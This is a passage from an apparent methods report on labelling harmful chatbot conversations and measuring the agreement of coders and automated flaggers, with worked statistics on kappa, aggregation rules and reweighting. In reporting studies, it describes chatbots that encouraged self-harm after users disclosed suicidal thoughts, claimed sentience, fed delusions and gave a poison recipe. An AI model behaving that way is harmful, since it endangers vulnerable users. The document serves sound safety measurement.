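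In the table above, the coders confuse hate with harassment on 15% of messages. Chance alone would produce 12.5%, so the left side is 0.15 / 0.125 = 1.2. The right side is 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.4. Merging the two categories therefore helps, because the left side is larger.

Merging the two categories that raters confuse most often can lower kappa. Warrens uses a study in which each parent in 200 couples chose one of three personality types for their oldest child, with a kappa of 0.492. The parents most often confused types 1 and 2, in 12% of families. Merging these lowers kappa to 0.308, because both types are so common that chance would produce even more confusion between them. Merging types 2 and 3, which the parents confused in only 8% of families, raises kappa to 0.560.

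Merging categories can raise kappa whether or not the new list is any better. Warrens raises kappa from 0.182 to 0.406 with three mergers in a table of five occupational categories, and warns that a merged scale may be more reliable but no longer make sense on its face. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) automates this kind of editing for a taxonomy of AI agents' errors. Four language models label the same records, and if their average kappa is below 0.75, the software generates proposals to merge, add or relabel categories and repeats the process. It also sets a minimum for coverage, but a single very broad category could meet that minimum and still be useless.

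Whether merging categories is worthwhile depends on how the operator uses the labels. Qwen3Guard, a flagger built by Alibaba's Qwen team (Qwen, 2025), puts hate speech, insults, defamation and discrimination into a single category of unethical acts. Coders using this list can't confuse hate speech with insults, but an operator can't use the labels to send the two to different reviewers or tell which is increasing.

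Splitting a category preserves detail, but it adds a boundary to dispute and leaves fewer positives in each category. Moore and colleagues cut their codebook from 53 codes to 28 but kept romantic interest separate from platonic affinity, although "I love you" can express either. This let them report that a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so, which a single code for affection would have hidden. A team can avoid choosing between splitting and merging by keeping the narrow categories and reporting agreement for both the narrow and the merged versions.

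### Rules for four hard cases

A written rule can settle a boundary case, but it usually excludes some texts that its authors would have wanted to catch.

Roleplay and fiction are one example of a disputed boundary. Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from their chatbot use. Their definition of delusional thinking excludes stories, games and films. It also excludes sexual roleplay unless the user explicitly endorses a delusion, such as that the chatbot is sentient. Without these exclusions, a flagger would count a fictional character's delusions as the user's own.

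But some of the participants' delusions grew out of fiction. One wrote stories about cosmology with a chatbot and eventually identified the chatbot with a mystical being from the texts. Another began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. A coder who applies the exclusion one message at a time could discard the whole period in which a story became a belief. Leaving roleplay out of a study altogether, as some research on relational risk does, would discard even more.

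Under a different rule, coders look past the fictional frame and judge what the user is trying to achieve. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had annotators write down each user's aim and then judge whether the prompt was harmful. The prompts were difficult for an automated classifier, and 70% of them were labelled adversarial in an earlier dataset. The annotators' kappa on harmfulness was 0.55, and their labels matched the earlier dataset's on only 72% of prompts. Agreement would probably be higher on easier prompts, but a novelist and a would-be poisoner can type the same words. Judging by intent would also exclude from the category a working recipe for poison that a chatbot gave to a real novelist.

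A rule that counts only what users mean literally would exclude figurative talk of dying, such as "this commute is killing me", but it would also exclude someone who hides a real intention in a joke or a euphemism. Moore and colleagues, whose code covers explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts, a desire for self-harm or an intent to die, acknowledge that there are many euphemisms for suicide. They counted "I don't want to be here anymore", which a stricter rule requiring a mention of death would exclude. Two of them checked every message that their flagger had marked, and upheld 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. Because they checked only flagged messages, they couldn't tell how many hidden expressions of real intent the flagger had missed.

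To separate religious belief from delusion, Moore and colleagues exclude commonly held beliefs, even false ones, and name astrology and common religions as examples. A user who believes that God answers prayers therefore doesn't get the delusion label. This rule differs from the psychiatric definition they cite, which depends on whether the person would give up the belief when faced with contrary evidence. The rule could exclude a user who stops taking insulin because they are certain that prayer has cured them, since belief in healing prayer is common. It also gives members of a small new religion less protection from the label than members of a large old one.

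Criticism of public figures is the only one of the four cases where anyone has counted the errors a rule causes. Berlin and Swanda's first set of rules for harassment excluded political criticism of public figures. They tested the rules on 392 conversations, and the published error rates imply that a model applying them caught about 14 of 40 cases of harassment. Of the 26 it missed, 17 were requests for fabricated, defamatory claims about named politicians. All four human annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment.

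Later revisions raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.47 to 0.65, but the rules still missed 48% of the cases. A rule that counted any fabricated claim about a named person would catch the defamation, but it would also flag satire. An exception for parody would prevent that, but a user could then get a defamatory article past the flagger by calling it a parody.

### Cisco's long rule documents

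Berlin and Swanda argue that much longer definitions can settle most boundary disputes. Both work at Cisco AI Defense, which provides content moderation to businesses, so their employer stands to gain if the method works. They have not released their rule documents, saying that people could misuse the examples. Outsiders therefore cannot check the rules or repeat the tests.

Each document covers one category. The harassment document, which runs to more than 300 lines, allows the reader to flag a conversation only if it has three elements: a real target, hostile personal intent, and targeting behaviour such as threats or a sustained campaign. It also contains exclusions, worked examples, rulings on edge cases and an instruction on how cautious to be when unsure.

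Language models draft much of the document. The team runs models from several vendors on the same conversations. When their outputs differ, software traces the difference to a section of the document and proposes an edit, which a person accepts, changes or rejects.

Every category has two labels. Intent records whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and content records whether harmful material appeared anywhere in the conversation. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows intent even if the chatbot refuses. A user who innocently asks for a summary of an abusive forum thread shows no intent, although the summary may contain harmful content. With two labels, coders no longer have to decide whether a refused request counts as harassment. An operator can also block harmful content regardless of intent, or log intent so that a security team can look for repeat abusers.

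Berlin and Swanda tested the method on harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. GPT-5.4 labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, under six definitions. Four were published definitions from OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, AILuminate and Nvidia's AEGIS. The other two were Cisco's own one-paragraph definition and its full document. People and models then labelled the same conversations using the full documents.

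In a more realistic test, six models labelled 1,200 WildChat conversations per category, first using the paragraph and then the full document. Each set contained 200 suspected positives and 1,000 conversations presumed harmless. Berlin and Swanda weighted the results to reflect ordinary traffic.

| Disagreements per 1,000 conversations | Hate speech | Harassment | Non-violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
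| Between definitions (HarmBench) | 3 to 20 | In between | 209 to 587 |
| Three people not unanimous on intent (HarmBench) | 23.0 | 43.4 | 301.0 |
| Three models not unanimous on intent (HarmBench) | 13.5 | 37.9 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini against Claude Opus 4.6 on intent, paragraph (WildChat) | 2.9 | 22.9 | 7.2 |
| The same two models, full document (WildChat) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

Definitions of non-violent crime diverge widely because a paragraph can't fully specify whether offences such as copyright infringement, drug manufacture and hacking count. Berlin and Swanda attribute the low figures for hate speech to its tight boundaries. The rarity of hate speech may also partly explain them, since HarmBench has no category for it.

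The paper's headline result, a reduction in disagreement of up to 57 times, comes from harassment, where disagreement fell from 22.9 to 0.4. Other gains were far smaller. For hateful content, disagreement between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus fell only from 2.5 to 1.7, a drop well within the margin of error.

The weighting also makes the 0.4 hard to interpret. Suspected harassment makes up 0.88% of traffic, so one disagreement among the 200 suspected cases adds only 0.044 to the total, while one among the 1,000 presumed harmless conversations adds about 1. A total of 0.4 therefore means about nine disagreements over suspected cases and none over the rest. Berlin and Swanda report as few as 16 harassment positives under the full document, so nine disagreements could affect a large share of them. The clear gain was on the presumed harmless conversations, where disagreements fell from at least 14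 under the paragraph definition to none.

### Whether model labels should be the reference

Berlin and Swanda conclude from these results that models reading long rule documents should produce the reference labels. Their premise is that disagreement shows a definition to be incomplete. It often does, but coders also misapply complete definitions. In the 91 HarmBench conversations they examined, where the majority of people disagreed with the majority of models about intent, people tended to file a request under one category and not consider the others, although each rule document called for a separate judgment. They also concede that one model can label the same borderline conversation differently on different runs. Agreement does not show that a definition is complete either, since models with similar training may fill a gap in the same way.

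A longer definition removes some disagreement, but the added rules can also create disputes. The three strongest models still had 191 disagreements on WildChat, counting intent and content separately. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample by hand and found that in most cases each model had cited a real provision, but a different one. In more than 20 cases, a rule about the presence of slurs conflicted with an exception for educational use.

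Some of the gain may also come from narrowing the category rather than clarifying it. The harassment document allows a flag only when all three elements are unambiguously present, and coders will rarely disagree about a category that almost nothing fits. Berlin and Swanda did not test which parts of the documents produced the improvement.

Better evidence supports the claim that capable models follow long rules more consistently than people do, but the size of the gap is uncertain. For non-violent crime, three people disagreed on about 118 of the 392 conversations, while three models disagreed on 33. A single dispute, over whether to flag piracy, may account for most of this difference. The document lists piracy as a crime, but three of the four annotators did not flag a question about downloading a copyrighted film for free. Berlin and Swanda count 100 similar cases.

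The models also had an advantage because the team had spent months revising the documents wherever models disagreed. People might have done better if the team had revised the documents wherever people disagreed. Small models did not share this advantage. When GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus, it flagged too much in 93% of cases, often because it flagged harmful keywords without applying the exclusions.

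Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because consistency with a document does not show that the document is right. Models that followed the first harassment document perfectly would all have agreed that requests to fabricate claims about politicians were not harassment, and only a comparison with human judgment would have revealed the error.

The hate speech document also had a gap, since Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that it does not address genocide denial. One annotator in four flagged a request for an article arguing that the Armenian Genocide's death toll was grossly inflated. Either a majority vote or a strict reading of the rules would have discarded that annotator's label. Model labels can be a good record of what a document requires, but a team also needs people who are free to disagree with the document.

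### Disagreement as information about values

Berlin and Swanda want coders to apply the written rule regardless of their own opinion of it. Other researchers regard some disagreement among coders as information about how people's values differ and want to preserve it.

In an early example, *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the US from a range of ages and ethnic groups to rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They removed 19 raters for low-quality work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the usual three to five. A safety expert's label differed from the majority's on 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%.

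These figures show how much a label can depend on the rater, but not why. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rating as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions, on topics as different as violence and brand promotion. Some raters may simply have been more thorough than others. Aroyo and colleagues say they cannot yet separate sincere differences of belief from rater error or poor task design.

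Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to separate them by working out each DICES rater's personal rules. They used a language model to mark which concepts, such as the chatbot changing the subject, appeared in each conversation. They then used software to search for simple combinations of concepts that predicted a rater's "unsafe" labels, and to compare these with combinations learned from the expert's labels.

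Some raters chose "unsafe" because of what the user wrote, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Oesterling and colleagues class this as a failure to follow instructions. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. Here the instructions were ambiguous about whether changing the subject was good enough.

Oesterling and colleagues attribute other differences to values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before asking, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennial raters considered this response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. But the chatbot also changed the subject, which the same study elsewhere treats as an ambiguity in the instructions. A clear rule might have led the two age groups to agree, and one conversation is weak evidence about a generation's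 values. Oesterling and colleagues note that unclear instructions and differing values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

Their finding about majority votes does not depend on that distinction. For most demographic groups, they found distinctive rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Training a flagger on majority labels would leave out these groups' objections.

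Differences in labels between languages can also be mistaken for differences in values. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten language models 500 prompts, many about caste, religion or politics, in each of 12 South Asian languages, and GPT-4o labeled the replies. Replies to all 12 versions of a prompt got the same label only 12.8% of the time. The replies may have differed between languages, or GPT-4o may have judged similar replies inconsistently. Because the labels came from a model, they don't show that Tamil and Punjabi speakers disagree about harm.

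### One threshold for contested cases

Even when a disagreement reflects real differences in values, a flagger must either flag a text or not. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. Qwen trained pairs of models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one flagged more readily than the other, and applied the label wherever their classifications conflicted. The label therefore marks texts near a classifier's boundary rather than recording disagreement among people, and some of these texts may be merely unusual.

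The middle label passes the decision to the operator, who can run the flagger in strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe. For Qwen's largest version, the choice changes F1 considerably on two sets of prompts that other teams had labelled:

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |

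The line falls in different places in these datasets, so no single mode suits both. Qwen's reported averages use whichever mode scored higher on each dataset. An operator without labelled examples of its own traffic could not make that choice. It would be sensible to send texts labelled controversial to a human reviewer, but the reviewer would still have to decide what to do with them.

Records of disagreement can help an operator choose a threshold, though it still has to choose one. Of the 350 conversations in DICES, an operator that followed the expert would flag about 105 that the majority considered safe and pass about 14 that the majority considered unsafe. An operator with only the final labels would not know it was making this trade-off, but one with the individual ratings could set a different threshold for each action. For example, it could count a conversation in its statistics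 when a third of raters consider it unsafe, but block a reply only when most of them do.

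## Judging a message, a conversation or a history

Every threshold applies to a particular stretch of text, such as one reply, a whole conversation or everything a user has written in a month. Researchers call this stretch the unit of analysis, and a rate means little without it. According to heise's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users but only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of emotional overreliance in 9.8% of users' messages and 63.2% of conversations. Overreliance could therefore seem unusual or normal, depending on which of these two figures a reader saw.

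The unit also determines which harms a flagger can find. Suppose the user in the invented exchange writes "Are you free tonight?" to the chatbot every evening for four months, and turns down friends' invitations so they can talk to it. No single message is harmful, and a coder who sees only one has no reason to suspect dependence. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar point about supportive replies, which may be appropriate individually but can deepen overreliance if they keep encouraging the user to withdraw from other people.

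Delusions can build up in the same way, even across conversations. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality. The participant pasted the message into several conversations, revising it each time, and the chatbot eventually claimed that the participant had built "a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". A coder who saw the message only once could reasonably take it for a creative-writing prompt.

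Some categories hardly make sense for a single message. Nguyen and colleagues' coders labelled individual messages in context and found compulsive return to the chatbot only once in 12,726 user messages. The behaviour may be rare, but it would show up more clearly in how often a person opens the app. Measuring that requires timestamps, and fewer than half of the participants' exports had usable ones.

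A reply that gives a suicidal user a method is harmful whatever surrounds it, so a larger unit isn't always better. A unit that is easy to count may also not suit the harm being judged. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, warns that cutting talk shows into 30-second intervals can separate questions from their answers. Cutting chat logs into blocks of ten messages could do the same.

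### Turning message flags into a conversation flag

Many flaggers label messages, so a developer who wants to label conversations needs an aggregation rule to combine the results. The simplest rule is to flag a conversation if the flagger marks any message in it. If the flagger wrongly marks a share p of harmless messages, and its errors are independent of each other, a harmless conversation of n messages has this chance of a false flag:

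1 − (1 − p)^n

If a flagger wrongly marks 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it has a 13% chance of marking at least one message in a harmless conversation of 14 messages, the median length in Moore and colleagues' logs. For 200 messages, the chance is 87%. To lower that chance to 1%, the flagger could wrongly mark only about one harmless message in 20,000.

This rule makes long conversations look more harmful than short ones even when neither contains anything harmful. In a sample of 1,000 harmless conversations, 900 with 14 messages and 100 with 200, the long ones make up 10% of the sample but would receive 42% of the false flags. If a study used this rule and found that harm increases with conversation length, part of that increase would come from false flags.

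The rule's advantage is that it catches repeated harm even with a weak flagger. A flagger that catches each harmful message 60% of the time, again independently, has a 97% chance of catching at least one of four harmful messages.

In practice, errors tend to cluster. A flagger that treats one line of role-play as literal will probably do the same with the next. Suppose it makes all its errors in the 5% of conversations that are role-play, where it wrongly marks 20% of messages. Its overall error rate is still 1%, but the any-message rule now wrongly flags only about 5% of conversations, whether short or long. The table compares this rule with two stricter ones.

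| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | Independent errors, 14 messages | Independent errors, 200 messages | Clustered errors, 14 messages | Clustered errors, 200 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any message marked | 13% | 87% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Five or more messages marked | Under 0.1% | 5.2% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| At least 10% of messages marked | 0.8% | Under 0.1% | 4.0% | 5.0% |

Stricter aggregation rules remove most false flags when errors are independent. They don't remove the false flags on long role-play conversations, which have about 40 wrongly marked messages each and so exceed all three thresholds. To remove those, a developer has to fix the definition or the flagger.

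Stricter rules also miss real cases. A rule that requires five marked messages can never flag a conversation of four messages. A proportion rule can miss a serious passage in a long conversation. If 15 of 200 messages are about suicide and the rest are about homework, the marked share is 7.5%, below the 10% threshold. Either rule would miss a conversation with one very dangerous reply.

The choice of rule can change a published result severalfold. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, simulated users in suicidal crisis and found at least one harmful behaviour in 46.7% of Claude Sonnet 5's conversations, but five or more in only 10.0%. They counted behaviours rather than messages, so one bad reply can contribute several. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, only 11 of the 114 conversations would count as overreliant if the rule required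 signs in at least half of the user's messages.

Developers can also combine rules. Liao and colleagues score a chatbot as having recognised a user's risk if it did so in at least 60% of the turns where risk was present. But a chatbot that misses a turn about planning or attempting suicide gets at most partial credit, so that good performance on other turns cannot make up for the most serious failure.

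Sequence rules take the order of messages into account. Moore and colleagues checked what chatbots wrote in the three messages after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, and found that the chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases. A count of marked messages would not show that the encouragement followed the disclosure. Sequence rules also produce few false flags when errors are independent. At a 1% error rate, the chance of wrongly marking a given user message and then at least one of the next three messages is about 0.03%. But a three-message window misses a chatbot that returns to the subject ten messages later.

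### Same label, different passages

Coders sometimes highlight the passage in which a harm occurs instead of labelling every message. They may then agree on the label but not on where the passage begins and ends. Suppose two coders read a conversation of 20 messages and both find a delusion. One marks messages 5 to 12 and the other marks 9 to 16. They agree that the conversation contains a delusion, but have only four marked messages in common.

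*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes a common way of comparing passages that counts only exact matches as agreement, which would give these coders a score of 0. Cohen's kappa, calculated message by message, would be 0.17, but it treats the labels as 20 separate decisions when each coder chose one continuous passage.

Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing, the task of dividing a text into units, keeps each marked passage together. It has the same form as ordinary alpha, and for marked against unmarked text the calculation is:

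- Observed disagreement: the coders differ on messages 5 to 8 and 13 to 16, which is 8 of 20, or 0.40.
- Expected disagreement: together the coders marked 16 messages and left 24 unmarked, making 40 labels. Pairing these at random, but never pairing a marked passage or an unmarked message with itself, gives 2 × 16 × 24 / (40² − 8² − 8² − 24) = 0.53.
- Alpha = 1 − 0.40 / 0.53 = 0.25

If the same two passages came from a conversation of 200 messages, alpha would rise to 0.48, because the coders would also agree on 180 more unmarked messages. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) reports a similar effect for personal information in documents, where agreement looked somewhat better when measured per character than per passage because unmarked characters counted too.

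Krippendorff offers another version of alpha that ignores text neither coder marked, and one that compares only the categories given to overlapping passages. In his worked example, agreement is 0.34 on which text is relevant and 0.46 on its category. Reporting the two scores separately helps a team see whether its coders need better rules for boundaries or for categories.

These measures are harder to use than kappa. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes the unitizing form of alpha as particularly complicated to implement, and James notes that measures of agreement on passages generally have no standard scale for interpreting scores. Whether a team needs such a measure depends on how it uses the passages. Both coders in the example would report a delusional episode eight messages long, so their disagreement wouldn't affect a study of how long episodes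 last. But it would matter a great deal in a study of what triggers them, because the coders would look for the trigger in different places.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

A chatbot can respond to risk that builds up over several conversations only if it has some information from the earlier ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one way to provide this, called safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short, factual notes about earlier signs of risk. ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI distinguishes them from ChatGPT's general memory of a user.

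Mental health professionals advised on when the system should write a summary, how much earlier context might matter and how long the model should consider it. OpenAI doesn't publish the resulting rules or time limits.

The company tested the changes on difficult conversations that imitate high-risk situations, measuring how often the model gave the intended safe response.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
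|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI gives no starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% of responses, or from 60% to 90%.

The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality in more than 4,000 evaluations, though OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model scored them. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries.

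The results are reasonable evidence that earlier context helps the model respond to the risks OpenAI simulated. They don't show how often the system writes a summary about someone who is not at risk. The lower factuality score matters because an error in a summary can affect more than one conversation. If a novelist researches a character's suicide and the summary records the character's suicidal thoughts as the novelist's own, ChatGPT may misread later requests for as long as OpenAI keeps the summary.

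### The cost of more context

Context can clarify a message that is ambiguous by itself. "I'd be lost without you" may be a joke about a visa application or a sign of dependence, and the previous few messages will often show which. Coders can read this context and still label only one message. Moore and colleagues, for instance, showed coders the three preceding messages.

At the average message lengths in Nguyen and colleagues' data, however, a 200-message conversation has about 5,900 words and takes about 25 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reading one message and the three before it takes about half a minute, so a team could label about 50 messages this way in the time it takes to label one long conversation.

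More context may also lower agreement, because coders can notice or remember different parts of a long conversation. The evidence is mixed. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the only two categories with an alpha below 0.60 were compulsive return and distress after a conflict, both of which depend on earlier events. But median alpha was slightly higher for harms (0.78) than for signs of overreliance (0.73), even though coders had to judge from the surrounding dialogue whether each harm was linked to the chatbot. Researchers could test this directly by giving comparable coders the same messages with different amounts of context.

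Later messages can help a coder decide what a user meant, but a flagger that must block a reply before the user sees it has to act without them. If the reference labels depend on later messages, some of the flagger's apparent errors will be cases it lacked the information to get right.

Judging a user's history also requires storing it, and perhaps having someone read it. In 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described sending conversations to human reviewers when users appeared to be planning to harm others, and referring some of those cases to the police. The company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

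AI companies have taken different approaches to storing customer data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic required business customers using its most capable models to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic argued that it needed the data to detect attacks spread over several requests.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across interactions that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert. This protects privacy, but OpenAI's staff cannot check whether an alert was correct unless the customer chooses to share the text. The system is for business and API customers, so it doesn't settle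 how much history a company should keep about consumers who confide in a chatbot.

### What a study should report

Researchers should state whether each label applies to a message, a passage, a conversation or a user, and whether they counted messages from the user, the chatbot or both. For conversations and histories, they also need to explain where the unit ends. A person may keep one chat open for months or start a new one every day, so a conversation in one study can be as long as a history in another.

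A validation study should also specify how many messages coders could see before and after the target message, and whether the flagger was given the same ones. If coders read the whole conversation but the flagger was given only five messages on either side, a disagreement may come from missing context rather than a misreading.

Researchers who combine labels should report the exact rule, the distribution of conversation lengths, the error rate per message and results under at least one other rule. They should also measure agreement on the unit they draw conclusions about, since high agreement on messages doesn't guarantee high agreement on conversations. An adequate description might read: "We labelled chatbot messages, showing coders and the flagger the ten preceding messages. We counted a conversation as positive if at least three chatbot messages were positive, and we report results for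 a threshold of one as well."

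## Checking an automated flagger against people

Once a team has decided what a label applies to, it can check a flagger against people. It draws a sample of texts, has people label them without seeing the flagger's output, and compares the two sets of labels one category at a time. It should fix the flagger's prompt and threshold before drawing the sample, because a flagger tuned on the test texts will do better on them than on new ones.

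Labelling has to be blind because people drift towards an answer they have already seen. SalamahBench's experts may have drifted in this way towards the categories proposed to them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tests whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue, carries the same risk because its labelling form showed the model's verdict.

A random sample contains few cases of a rare harm, so most teams enrich it, often by adding messages the flagger has already marked.

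### Reweighting an enriched sample

Suppose a flagger marks 2,000 of 100,000 messages. A team labels 200 of the marked messages and 200 of the others.

| | All messages | Sample | Harmful in sample | Messages each one stands for | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 200 | 2 | 490 | 980 |

In the raw sample, the flagger caught 120 of 122 harmful messages, a recall of 98%. But each unflagged message in the sample represents 490 unflagged messages, so the two misses represent about 980 harmful ones. After reweighting, the flagger caught 1,200 of an estimated 2,180 harmful messages, a recall of 55%. The estimated base rate is 2.2%, compared with 30.5% in the raw sample. Precision stays at 60% because the team drew its 200 flagged messages at random from all the flagged ones.

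Reweighting removes the distortion but leaves a lot of uncertainty. Estimated recall would be 71% if the team had happened to find one miss instead of two, and 38% if it had found four. Labelling more flagged messages would not help, since the uncertainty comes from the unflagged ones.

A risk score can direct labelling towards likely cases. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest runs daily to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy. Each item's chance of being selected for labelling rises with its views and risk score, and the team weights each selected item by one divided by that chance. Every item keeps some chance of selection, so a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

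Pinterest uses a language model to label its sample, and Dobi and colleagues show why the model's false positives matter more than its misses. If 0.1% of content breaks a policy and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false and the measured rate of violations is nearly double the true rate. If the model instead missed a tenth of the real violations, the measured rate would be only a tenth too low.

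### The delusional-spiral inventory

Moore and colleagues report their check in enough detail for readers to redo the arithmetic. Their 28 codes include sycophancy, delusional content, declarations of attachment, self-harm and violence. In three rounds, they labelled messages themselves, compared their labels with a model's and rewrote the codebook where the two differed.

A version of Google's Gemini 3 then read all 391,562 messages and scored each from 0 to 10 on every code that applied to its sender. The cutoff for a flag was 7 for most codes, but 9 for codes about self-harm and violence and a few others. The higher cutoff gives up some recall for precision.

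The test used 560 messages, with 10 that the model had marked and 10 random ones for each code. Three of the seven labellers labelled each message without seeing the model's answer. All seven were co-authors of the study, so their agreement may partly reflect conventions they never wrote down. The table compares the model's labels with the majority label.

| | Flagged half | Random half | All 560 |
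|---|---|---|---|
| Model and people both say yes | 164 | 19 | 183 |
| Only the model says yes | 86 | 30 | 116 |
| Only people say yes | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Both say no | 28 | 225 | 253 |
| Percent agreement | 68.6% | 87.1% | 77.9% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 57.3% | 76.7% | 48.9% |
| Kappa, model against majority | 0.264 | 0.448 | 0.566 |
| Kappa among the people | 0.444 | 0.555 | 0.613 |

(Thirty messages in the flagged half count as "no" for the model because they scored below the final cutoffs.)

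The pooled kappa of 0.566 is higher than the kappa in either half, even though the pooled percent agreement, 77.9%, is the average of the two halves. This happens because kappa corrects for chance agreement. The model and the people both mostly answered no in the random half and yes in the flagged half, so they would often have matched by chance within each half. Pooling the halves balances the labels and lowers chance agreement to 48.9%, below its value in either half.

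The model's ability to tell the flagged half from the random half therefore raises pooled kappa. That ability is real, since people confirmed far more messages in the flagged half, but the size of the increase depends on the researchers' decision to make half the sample flagged messages. For ordinary messages in these logs, 0.448 is the more relevant figure. Pooling also raises the kappa among the people.

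The distortion is clearer in recall, which is 96% over the whole test but 76% in the random half, where the flagger did not help choose the messages.

### How the codes differ

Agreement varied widely between codes. The table gives six of the 28.

| Code | Kappa among people | Kappa, model against majority | Flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 0.933 | 0.900 | 9 of 10 |
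| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 0.792 | 0.886 | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot claims a unique connection | 0.560 | 0.612 | 7 of 11 |
| Chatbot facilitates violence | 0.880 | 0.300 | 3 of 10 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 0.167 | 0.237 | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot expresses platonic affinity | 0.111 | 0.028 | 1 of 6 |

Comparing the two kappas for a code helps show whether the problem lies with the flagger or the definition. People agreed closely on which messages facilitate violence, but the model also flagged others, so it probably misapplied a definition that people found clear. People barely agreed with each other on platonic affinity, and a better model would not fix that because it would have no stable human label to match. The code for unique connections, which would cover the reply in the invented exchange, falls between these two cases.

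Each row is based on 20 messages, and one changed label can move kappa by about 0.1, so small differences between codes mean little. A mismatch is also not always the model's mistake. In one case, all three people rejected the model's flag for summarising the user's words, but Moore and colleagues thought on review that the model was perhaps right.

Some of the study's most striking figures come from the weak codes. The model flagged 37.5% of chatbot messages as ascribing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. If people would confirm only 4 in 13 of those flags, the rate is nearer 12%, with a range of about 5% to 22% from sampling error alone. This estimate also assumes that the human majority is right, although the humans' agreement on this code had a kappa of only 0.167. Moore and colleagues recommend the tool only for broad statistics or for filtering messages before people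 read them.

Ten flags per code are too few for a reliable estimate of precision. The test confirmed 8 of 10 flags each for suicidal thoughts and violent thoughts. The manual check of every flagged message upheld 69 of 81 (85%) for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 (62%) for violent thoughts.

The test provides even weaker evidence about missed cases. Recall for suicidal thoughts was 100%, but only ten of the test messages were drawn at random. If one in every 1,000 user messages expressed suicidal thoughts that the model missed, a set of 100,000 would contain 100 missed cases, more than the 69 that people confirmed.

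### Correcting a flag rate

In the random half, the model flagged 49 of 280 messages (17.5%) and the human majority flagged 25 (8.9%), so a raw count of the model's flags would nearly double the rate. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this kind of error in medical screening tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models.

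The correction needs two error rates. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of harmless messages that the flagger leaves alone. One minus specificity is the false-positive rate. If θ is the true rate of the harm, r the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the flagged share p consists of the cases caught plus the false flags:

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for the true rate gives:

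θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

For Moore and colleagues' random half:

- r = 19 / 25 = 0.76
- f = 30 / 255 = 0.118
- θ = (0.175 − 0.118) / (0.76 − 0.118) = 0.089

The formula necessarily returns the 8.9% that people found, because the error rates come from the same 280 messages. It is useful for new messages that nobody has labelled. If the model flagged 20% of another set, the corrected rate would be 12.8%, but with large uncertainty. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 8% to 16%, which alone would put the corrected rate anywhere between 6% and 17%.

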